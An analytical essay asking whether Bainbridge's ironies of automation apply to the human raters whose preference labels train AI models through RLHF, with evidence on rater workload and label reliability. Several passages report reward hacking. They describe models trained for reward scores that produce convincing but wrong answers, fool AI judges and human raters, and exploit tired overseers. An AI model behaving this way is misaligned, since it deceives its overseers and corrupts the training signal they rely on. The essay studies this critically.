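# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the human raters of AI outputs: does rising workload make reward labels less reliable?

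## Bainbridge's argument and how human ratings train an AI model

An irony of automation occurs when automating work makes the part left to people harder or more critical, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge introduced the idea in 1983. She wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, and about the operator, the person in a control room beside machinery that mostly runs itself.

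Some people now do comparable work for AI models. Raters are paid to judge AI outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Developers store each choice as a reward label and train models on the labels. AI systems have begun to do part of the rating, which may leave people with the items the systems handle badly. If so, raters may be moving into the position of Bainbridge's operators, and their workload (the demands of a task relative to a person's capacity) may be rising in ways that make the labels less reliable.

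### The ironies

In a process plant, liquids and gases move through vessels and pipes, and their temperature, pressure and flow must stay close to their targets. Operators once controlled these by hand, adjusting a valve, watching the gauges and adjusting again. An automatic controller makes the same corrections continuously, so the operator's job changes from controlling the process to monitoring the controller.

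Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think of operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to get rid of them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in a running plant, and they automate only what they can work out how to automate. This leaves the operator with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Designers don't choose these tasks for how well people can do them, and often give little thought to supporting the operator.

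The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch for faults and step in when one occurs. Stepping in takes skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. That sense of timing fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a controller may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had developed through manual control before automation, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

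The operator who steps in also lacks a picture of what is going on. Operators on manual plants sometimes came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took it over. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this and has to act on very little information. The process is probably misbehaving in some unusual way, and every clumsy correction creates more work. Bainbridge argued that an operator at that moment should be more skilled and less busy than usual, but automation tends to produce the opposite.

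Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a quiet display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants require operators to write down readings so that they stay attentive, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

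Bainbridge's most awkward case is a person supervising a computer that does the job better. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, considers more variables and applies its criteria more exactly. The company then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a weak basis for overruling them. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". As a partial solution, she proposed that the computer use methods, and work at a speed, that a person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

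Bainbridge's most important point for raters comes near the end of the paper, where she wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. The easy parts kept operators in practice and up to date on the state of the plant, so the same hard task becomes harder without them. She allowed an exception for plants where alarms go off many times a day. Operators there get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it, so losing skill is much less of a concern. Operators may need the most training for the most successful automated systems, because they rarely have to intervene in them.

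When Bainbridge wrote her paper, some people were calling for humans to be removed from dangerous systems altogether. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident in 1979, and investigators named operator error among the causes. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch recounts how managers, designers and regulators concluded that fewer operators would mean fewer errors. Bainbridge and Jens Rasmussen, a researcher based in Denmark, were among those who explained why removing operators would make things worse. Before then, many engineers had modelled the operator as a component with predictable behaviour, a sort of servomechanism.

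Bainbridge's paper became a classic. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by early November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on cockpit automation, which raised several of the same problems. He judged that those problems remained unsolved. The citations show that the paper was influential, but not that its claims are true. It is a few pages of argument with no new experiment, and the studies of computer aiding that Bainbridge reviewed had mixed results. There was already some independent support for the argument. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch cites, people noticed system failures better when controlling by hand than when monitoring an automated system. None of this work involved grading writing, so whether the argument applies to raters depends on what they do and how their judgements are used.

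### From one rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes the standard method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can continue a text and train it on example answers until it responds usably to questions and instructions. Raters become involved after this training.

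A rater reads a prompt, such as a user's question, and two answers to it, A and B, then picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and one early project at the AI company Anthropic used eight points so that raters couldn't declare a tie. Lambert notes that developers still reduced these grades to A or B before training. The training data therefore doesn't distinguish a reluctant guess at the end of a shift from a confident, careful choice.

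The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the accumulated choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. A formula from Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

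Training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible by minimizing a penalty, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs in the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If a rater picks A, the penalty is about 0.13 and the scores barely change. If a rater picks B, the penalty is about 2.13 and training adjusts the scores roughly seven times as strongly. A label that contradicts the model's scores therefore has a large effect, whether the rater noticed something real or clicked the wrong button.

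If raters choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 1, whether or not those 73 choices were right. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, in more technical terms, that the score represents whatever features of the answers the raters actually used. If they used length because they had no time to check the facts, the score will track length.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is

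average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its possible outputs have moved from their starting values. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward score less influence on training. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so training too hard for a high score can produce poor answers that score well.

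No rater reads the answers during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's developers collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the answers. The reward model applies whatever it learned from the raters, correct or not, to these new answers. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same labels.

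### Where people still rate in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and human labels have two substitutes. With AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, compares or grades the answers. With automatically checkable rewards, a program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code runs as it should.

Cost pushes developers towards AI substitutes for human raters. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs under a cent. Machine-written example answers have largely replaced human-written ones. He reports that academic work finds AI preference labels do about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert recommends that beginners try AI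 feedback first and expects larger operations to bring people in later. In some of the research he cites, people label the difficult items and AI labels most of the rest. This arrangement most resembles the automated plants Bainbridge described.

He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The claim about human labels is in tension with another chapter of the same book, where he lists biases in human preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

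Developers publish little about how much they rely on raters. Anthropic confirms in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it works with data platforms whose workers do preference selection (choosing between answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, along with synthetic data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The summary gives no figure for how much of the preference data comes from people, so the share of Anthropic's training signal that depends on paid raters is not public.

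Human judgements also enter training less directly, for example through a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. This model is rewarded when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Two other signals help train it, but only this one is based directly on human comparisons. The rubrics then supply the rewards for training the model that writes the reports, so a few human labels can affect many rewards. The people who produce those labels have to compare whole research reports, which is much more work than comparing two short replies.

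### Five sources of workload

A claim that raters' workload is rising is hard to assess without knowing what kind of workload has increased. It helps to distinguish five sources: items per hour, difficulty per item, time pressure, hours on task, and monotony.

Items per hour is a count, while difficulty per item is how much reading, checking and thinking one judgement takes. Time pressure depends on how much time a rater has relative to what the item needs, so someone can judge sixty easy pairs an hour without hurrying but have to rush to judge four hard ones in the same time.

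Suppose a rater reads 250 words a minute and has to finish 40 pairs of answers an hour, or one pair every 90 seconds. If each answer is 150 words, reading a pair takes 72 seconds and leaves 18 seconds to decide. If each answer grows to 600 words, reading a pair takes nearly five minutes, so the rater can meet the quota only by skimming. A manager who looked only at the number of pairs rated per hour would not see this increase in workload.

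Hours on task means how long a person has been working, in one sitting or over a day. Monotony means how alike the items are and how rarely anything interesting appears. The two often go together, since long shifts tend to be dull, but either can occur without the other. Monotony may also change what a rater prefers, in addition to causing mistakes. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts a person's own preferences among the open questions about preference data. A rater who has read three hundred cheerful bulleted lists may come to like them less, or may stop noticing them.

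Bainbridge's operators have too much to do during a fault and too little the rest of the time, and a remedy for one problem can aggravate the other. During a fault they face difficulty and time pressure together, and she concluded that people who can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure are less effective under it. She described the job of an operator who has lost the skill to take over as one of the worst types, very boring but very responsible. At one plant she mentioned, the night shift switched the process back to manual unless management was present.

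Automation could therefore raise some sources of raters' workload and lower others. If an AI system takes the easy comparisons, the remaining raters will have harder items, but they will probably judge fewer per hour and find the work less monotonous. It is not obvious whether they would end up more strained. Bainbridge summarised a preliminary study of control rooms by Ekkers and colleagues, in which complex processes, coherent information and a process that operators could control well were each correlated with low stress and good health. Fast-changing processes were correlated with high stress. She warned that she was greatly simplifying these correlations, but they suggest that hard work need not wear people down, at least when they have good information and enough time.

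### Accuracy and reliability

The claim that labels have got worse also has two meanings, since they could have become less accurate or less reliable. Accuracy is how often a label matches a trusted reference answer. Reliability is how often the same rater on another occasion, or a different rater, gives the same judgement. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "reliable", because raters can repeat a label that shouldn't be trusted.

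Suppose five hurried raters compare two answers to the prompt "How many days did February have in 1900?" Answer A is "28". Answer B is "29, because 1900 is divisible by four and was therefore a leap year." All five choose B because it sounds carefully reasoned, and they choose it again when they see the same pair a week later. Their labels for this item are perfectly reliable but wrong, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A reward model trained on many labels like these will give high scores to confident explanations, and the raters' agreement will strengthen that tendency.

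When two raters disagree about a pair that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such pairs, their average error rate must be at least 10%. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, because both could be making the same errors. A developer who watches only the rate of agreement could therefore miss the February problem.

Many comparisons, however, have no right answer to look up, such as which of two condolence letters is warmer. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For such comparisons, a developer has to build a reference, perhaps from the judgments of experts given plenty of time, or give up on accuracy and measure only reliability. Reliability also needs careful interpretation, because two raters who disagree about a letter may simply have different tastes.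 Lambert also leaves open whether to treat that disagreement as noise or as information. Differences in taste are a much weaker explanation when one rater reverses their own choice on the same pair an hour later.

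## The case that the ironies apply to human raters

Two papers from 2026 argue that people are falling behind the AI systems they have to judge. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe AI outputs as growing longer, more complex and more strategically optimised, and the person who judges them as "fast becoming the weak link". They add that time pressure contributes to errors of judgement that training then builds into the AI system. They make these claims in their introduction, citing other work. Their own experiment addressed a different question by comparing the accuracy of people and AI models.

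Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) build directly on Bainbridge in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little direction, often demands more than its user can keep up with, because the agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can properly review them. This is a position paper, and most of it concerns people who use agents, such as programmers who approve an agent's next action. The link to raters is training. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary because it is easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, they train the next agent to write more summaries like it, and the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

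The case is most convincing as a sequence in which each irony makes the next worse. AI judges take over the comparisons they can settle, which leaves raters with the long and uncertain ones. Raters then get less practice with ordinary answers, and they rarely learn whether their choices were right. As the models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to spot. If the raters' employer keeps its old time limits, raters also have to rush. Their less reliable labels then train a model that is even harder to judge. The sequence as a whole is an argument rather than a finding, and the evidence for its parts varies a great deal.

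### From the control room to the rating queue

The designers Bainbridge described automated what they could and left the rest to people. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, describes a similar pattern in data work, where companies often give low-status workers around the world the tasks that machines do badly. In rating, these tasks would be the comparisons that an AI judge can't settle.

For this to be an irony, the cases left to people must also be harder for people, and they might not be. A joke that an AI judge misses may be obvious to a human reader. Shi and colleagues tested 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Three raters answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic. On the questions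 Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy was only 36.7%. The published figures imply that it was about 76% on the questions Sonnet got right. Questions that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too, which supports this step of the case.

The measurement doesn't show that raters' queues have already lost their easy items. Developers don't publish how they divide the work between human raters and AI judges. They also can't know in advance which items an AI judge will get wrong, so they would have to sort by something like its confidence. Raters would then receive some items the judge would have gotten right and some it would have gotten wrong.

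The second irony is that a person has to check a machine that does the job better. A rater is in this position when the model knows more about the subject and the rater cannot check the answer independently. People and AI were about equally accurate in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, but that is little evidence of how often raters are in this position. The researchers only used sets of questions on which an AI model had scored below 70% in a trial, because they wanted people and AI each to have something to contribute. This excluded the tasks AI does best, where a human check would be weakest.

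Accounts from raters suggest that some of them judge answers they can't assess. OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report in which Google's contract workers, without specific expertise, checked answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, says that Google had encouraged raters to skip material that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a rater could give an answer about drug interactions a good rating for its clear prose without knowing whether the dose was safe.

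The same report includes a survey of 160 US data workers from April to July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. Only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, gaps in training matter more as models improve. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that raters will also have to improve if their feedback is to remain useful.

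The irony of rare faults fits some rating work much better than the rest. A rater comparing two answers has to choose every time, so the job is never as empty as watching a steady dial. Someone who reads agent transcripts for dangerous actions is more like a control-room operator. If one transcript in 200 contains a serious fault and the rater reads ten a day, a fault turns up about once every four working weeks. Bainbridge's worry about vigilance could then apply, although reading a transcript demands more than watching a display. This part of the case rests on argument rather than measurement. The study by Shi and colleagues can't be used to estimate the fault rate, since they chose questions on which both people and models made many mistakes.

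Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge considered a similar idea for control rooms but thought artificially raising the failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the automatic controller. That objection seems weaker for raters, whose job is to doubt the output.

Better models can also make answers harder for raters to compare, because both answers may be good and the gap between them small. If the score gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2, raters under the Bradley–Terry formula pick the better answer 55% of the time instead of 73%, and a developer needs roughly twenty times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer is better. Each rating then takes more care and provides less information. This applies only if the gaps do shrink, and developers can avoid some of the problem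 by choosing pairs that differ more.

Lost practice has the least direct support. The worry is that raters who see only difficult cases will lose their sense of what an ordinary good answer looks like. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of fading skills, but much of it comes from people who use AI in their own work, such as essay writers and programmers. In the *Human-AI Complementarity* experiments, raters improved as they went along, until AI assistance no longer helped them. This is consistent with the worry, because they were still doing the task regularly, which is when Bainbridge expected people to keep their skills. Either skill or motivation could explain the improvement, but if practice improved them, taking it away could make them worse.

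Some raters have apparently given up practice at judging answers by handing the work to AI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) covers contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and reportedly lost their jobs after using AI tools. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) credits the news of OpenAI's trainers to the technology site 404 Media. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better learns little about judging answers, and the developer pays human rates for a label that an AI produced.

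Staff turnover changes how this irony would work, because many raters would leave before a skill had time to fade. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. Replacements might never have acquired the skill, so the unpractised next generation that Bainbridge feared could arrive within a year or two. Reassignment can have a similar effect without any automation. After one worker on Google projects had learned to evaluate a model's accuracy and tone, her tasks changed without warning. She then did something different every day and used little of what she had learned.

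The last irony concerns feedback. An operator who opens a valve sees the temperature change, but a rater who picks answer A is shown the next pair without learning whether the choice was right.

This irony has more evidence from actual raters than the others do, though the evidence is indirect. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked whether employers clearly stated the standards for staying in good standing, 50% of respondents called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some interviewees said they never learned why a task had been rejected. One business expert said that a non-expert reviewer had marked them down, and that managers then told them it was better to raise their average by completing more tasks than to appeal. Workers can't always ask colleagues for guidance instead. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor,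 forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions while expecting them to be 97% accurate.

Some raters do get feedback; one interviewee's employer graded him every week on quality-control tasks. A 97% target also implies that GlobalLogic had reference answers for at least some items, so it could presumably have told raters which ones they had missed. Poor feedback is therefore largely a management choice, not a product of automation, though it makes the other ironies worse.

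### Whether raters' workload is rising

These problems would matter more if raters' workload were also rising. Longer outputs would be the most direct cause, because they add reading to every item. Shi and colleagues state that outputs become longer and more complex with each generation of models, and Mitchell and colleagues say that an overseer must follow a massive amount of material. Some raters now compare whole research reports, so a general increase in length is plausible, but neither paper gives measurements over time to show that the typical item is getting longer.

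The move to expert tasks also makes each item harder than choosing the better of two short replies. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes another project, in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal response to each and a checklist of what made the response ideal.

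But workload depends on the person as well as the task, and these raters often bring more expertise. In a survey commissioned by the labelling company Scale AI, Oxford Economics (2025) found that 84% of US respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. A lawyer grading a legal brief may be under less strain than a generalist checking a medication dose. The benefit disappears if employers ignore the expertise they recruit. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project had sought biology experts, then given them the same work as everyone else.

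The best evidence on time pressure also comes from that survey. About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping lets a rater avoid guessing, but raters may keep passing on the most demanding items until someone rushes them.

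Workers described working under these limits. A contractor on Google projects checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A rater at the contractor Telus had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If the decision took ten minutes, the rater would still be paid for five. On some projects, a former worker for the platform Outlier was expected to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts in five minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,250-word essay takes the whole five minutes and leaves no time to grade it. Some of Outlier's longer tasks expired after an hour, and a worker who hadn't finished was paid nothing.

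These limits are tight, but there is no good evidence that they have tightened. The Bloomberg report that OSnews quotes found deadlines as short as three minutes in 2023, and six Google contract workers said then that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. The three-minute limit in 2023 and the five-minute limit in 2025 don't show a trend, because the tasks and employers differed. Time pressure could still have risen, even if the limits stayed the same, if the answers have grown longer.

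Other changes give raters more items without making each one harder. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, and that one team of raters learned its workload would increase. The company had about 1,800 workers in January and about 1,400 raters when the article appeared in May. If the total amount of rating stayed the same, each person would have had nearly 30% more to do, but the article doesn't give that total. According to Futurism, Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered its workers a very similar one that started at $16, with "higher hour caps" and a steadier supply of tasks. Someone who took the offer could rate more items in a week, and would need to work about 31% longer at the starting rate to earn the same money.

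Many data workers do not work long hours. DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) found that data workers there spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, although 15% worked seven days a week. Fortune gives a range of 10 to 40 or more hours at Mercor. The median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was 29 paid hours. Rating hours can understate fatigue, since 55% of those respondents had at least one other job. Many also had too little rating to do, with 66% spending at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Raters, like control-room operators, can alternate between long idle periods and rushed work.

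Public preference data can't show how these pressures have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the available datasets usually lack direct measures of raters' workload, breaks and time on task. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, rather than people who compare answers. The paper's proposal that strain shifts what raters prefer is a hypothesis. The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity covered a single period, so it shows that many raters felt rushed in 2025, but not whether they were more rushed than raters two years earlier.

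## The case that they do not apply, or that workload is not the limit

Raters' workload could rise without making reward labels worse. Rating differs from running a plant in ways that may remove the worst problems Bainbridge described, and several raters can make up for one another's mistakes. Raters may also mislabel answers because they couldn't judge them however much time they had, and some of what looks like error may be honest disagreement.

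### A pair of answers can wait

Bainbridge's operator has to manage a process that keeps changing. She wrote that the right remedy depends partly on how fast the process changes and how simple and cheap it is to shut down. Where shutdown is easy, she advised shutting the plant down automatically. The serious problems arise with a process like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise.

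Rating is easy to interrupt because the answers on the screen don't change while the rater reads them. The rater can reread them or come back later, and doesn't need to arrive half an hour early to get a feel for them, as a plant operator might for a running process. Mistakes also take longer to do harm. An operator's error can damage a plant within minutes, while a wrong label is stored with thousands of others until training starts. Before then, the developer can have someone else check it, collect it again or discard the whole batch.

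Some rating work seems unhurried as described. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI choose a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt and summarise what they think the user wants before they rate and critique the responses. Other contractors review this kind of work, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

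But employers often take away the freedom to pause. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, a personal account of AI training work, recalls tools that gave a task to someone else once the expected time ran out. Salomons was quick with a computer but still had to rush. A rater at GlobalLogic, the Google contractor, told the Guardian that her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, according to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If a task had two such responses, reading them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, so the change would have cut the time for checking from 26 minutes to 11. This is one person's account, but it describes the same job before and after the limit was tightened.

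Raters can't always skip prompts, either. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* quotes Google's late-2024 policy: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, however, a Google spokesperson said that raters' feedback helps measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the Google examples are evidence of rushed evaluation, and only indirectly of rushed reward labels.

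The delay before training also makes mistakes harder to notice. An operator can see the effect of a clumsy correction on the gauges, but a wrong label looks like a right one until somebody checks it, and a reviewer with no time to look up the facts will probably miss the error too.

So the emergency takeover has no real counterpart in rating, but several of the other ironies don't depend on a process that keeps moving. A rater who can pause can still receive only the hard cases that automation leaves, and lose practice with ordinary answers. Extra time also doesn't fully solve Bainbridge's "impossible task", because it lets a rater keep up with a better computer but doesn't make the rater's judgement good enough to overrule it.

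### Several people can rate the same item

If three people compare the same two answers and one of them is exhausted, the other two can outvote that person's mistake. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

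Shi and colleagues found the benefit of larger panels by accident. On one set of factual questions, ratings from an earlier stage were left in the data for the group that worked without AI help. That group had about seven ratings per question, while the groups with AI help had about three. The larger panels voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

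Developers get some of this protection even when they pay for only one label per item. A reward model learns patterns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so scattered mistakes partly offset each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this point, although they worry more than most about strained raters. If strain pushes different raters in different directions around a stable preference, its effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

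But voting helps much less when raters make the same mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if strain is common and biases judgements in one direction, collecting more labels will not remove the bias, even if the raters never influence one another. Raters with the same employer, schedule and exposure to upsetting material may also develop similar errors, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent people would. Nobody has directly measured how strongly raters' errors are correlated.

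Time limits seem a likely source of shared errors, because everyone on a project may face the same limit and fall for the same confident answer, as in the February example. Secret use of AI seems to be another, because the votes of two contractors who ask the same chatbot amount to roughly one independent opinion. One of Cox's sources said that employers had caught "tons" of people doing this in a group of thousands.

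Developers may not collect several ratings per item to guard against tired raters' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why people label the same text differently, notes that major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or merge several labels into one. Developers' private datasets may be different. Rating every item three times also triples the work, which will tire raters further if the same people have to do it by the same deadline.

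### A rested rater can still be fooled

One argument is that raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, so they would make the same mistakes even with more rest and time. Shi and colleagues expect human feedback to become unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them, because it can then reward behaviour that only appears correct.

Their experiment gives this argument some support. Raters signed up for sessions of about an hour, so long shifts probably don't explain their 62.5% accuracy. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. On the test questions, panels of three without AI help were right about 85% of the time when judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe and about 80% of the time on factual questions, but only 47% of the time when judging whether a model was lying. The researchers add that taking much longer didn't consistently make people more accurate.

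Reward labels can be unreliable even without fatigue, since AI judges don't get tired but can still be fooled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes how a model trained to satisfy an AI judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Such answers can also fool judges from other model families, so adding a second judge may not help. Researchers have reported that trained models can mislead human raters too.

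However, what a person can judge depends partly on how much time they have. A rater who doesn't know whether a drug dose is safe may be able to find out in ten minutes, but not in two. Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign some raters more time, so the longer times may reflect harder questions or a more cumbersome screen. They also paid a fixed $15 per session, which rewards people for finishing quickly. They withdrew one set of reasoning problems partly because its complexity was causing long delays, so the most time-consuming items may be missing from their results.

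The same problem affects *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study in which people questioned a language model about its answers. The paper lists several reasons why the study may have missed the expected effects. Two are that people may have spent too little time on each question (a median of seven minutes) and that online participants vary in how much effort they make. In an experiment like this, a lack of time or interest could look like a lack of ability.

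Workload and the rater's knowledge can each be the limit, for different items. Workload can only worsen a judgement that the rater could otherwise have made well. A rater will get an obvious comparison right even in a hurry, and will get one far beyond their knowledge right only by luck, even with plenty of time. Workload matters for the items in between. As models improve, some items will become too hard for raters to judge, and workload will matter less for those. If answers mostly get longer but raters can still check them, workload will matter more.

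### Disagreement can be information

Some researchers object to treating all disagreement between raters as a fault. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call it noise when it comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from people's differing beliefs and experiences. A disagreement about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document is noise, while one about whether a sentence is sexist may be signal.

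Forcing agreement on subjective questions can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked so hard to get consistent labels that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

Fatigue can hardly explain the low agreement in their own survey. Eighty people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each had a practice question first, saw ten questions and finished in under ten minutes. Agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers had picked questions on which two AI filters disagreed, so these were probably borderline cases.

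Preference labels seem to contain a lot of this kind of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. A developer who treated the disagreement rate as an error rate would therefore greatly overestimate the number of bad labels.

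Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, make a broader case for human variability. They apply Bainbridge's idea to the field that studies people at work, which they accuse of treating variation in what people do as a defect. They argue that designers never fully anticipate real working conditions, so most systems work only because people adapt. One of their examples is a set of monitors for heart surgery. Anaesthetic teams had to work out an elaborate routine for setting up the monitors before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They called the result the "normal" screen, although the equipment showed it only when they configured it. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that this kind of variability is "an indispensable asset".

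This applies only partly to rating. A rater who notices that the guidelines don't fit a strange prompt, and writes a comment explaining why, is doing what the anaesthetists did. But switching from answer A in the morning to answer B in the evening isn't a useful adaptation. Hollnagel and Dekker are defending people's ability to fill the gaps in a design, not inconsistent labels.

The best reply to the whole argument is to look at changes within one rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate lasting differences between raters, such as background and beliefs, from shifts in the same rater as working conditions change. Lasting differences may help a developer understand the variety of users, but a preference that appears in the fourth hour of work mostly reflects the working conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists such drift among the common errors in preference data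 and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits.

Kraus and Kroll expect some disagreement to be noise, even in subjective tasks, and warn that long or complex tasks raise the risk of errors from fatigue. They advise keeping tasks short or breaking them into small pieces. Lasting differences in taste also can't explain a rise in disagreement over time, unless the raters or the items have changed.

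### What each view predicts

A developer could test these views by changing the working conditions while keeping the items the same. More time or rest should restore accuracy if load is the limit, but not if ability is. If redundancy is enough, the combined labels should stay accurate even when individual raters get worse. If disagreement mostly reflects taste, raters should keep differing from one another while each remains consistent in their own choices.

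| View | Effect of more time or rest | Effect of combining several raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Load is the limit | Accuracy recovers | Helps if tired raters make different mistakes |
| Ability is the limit | Accuracy hardly changes | Helps little if the same answers fool everyone |
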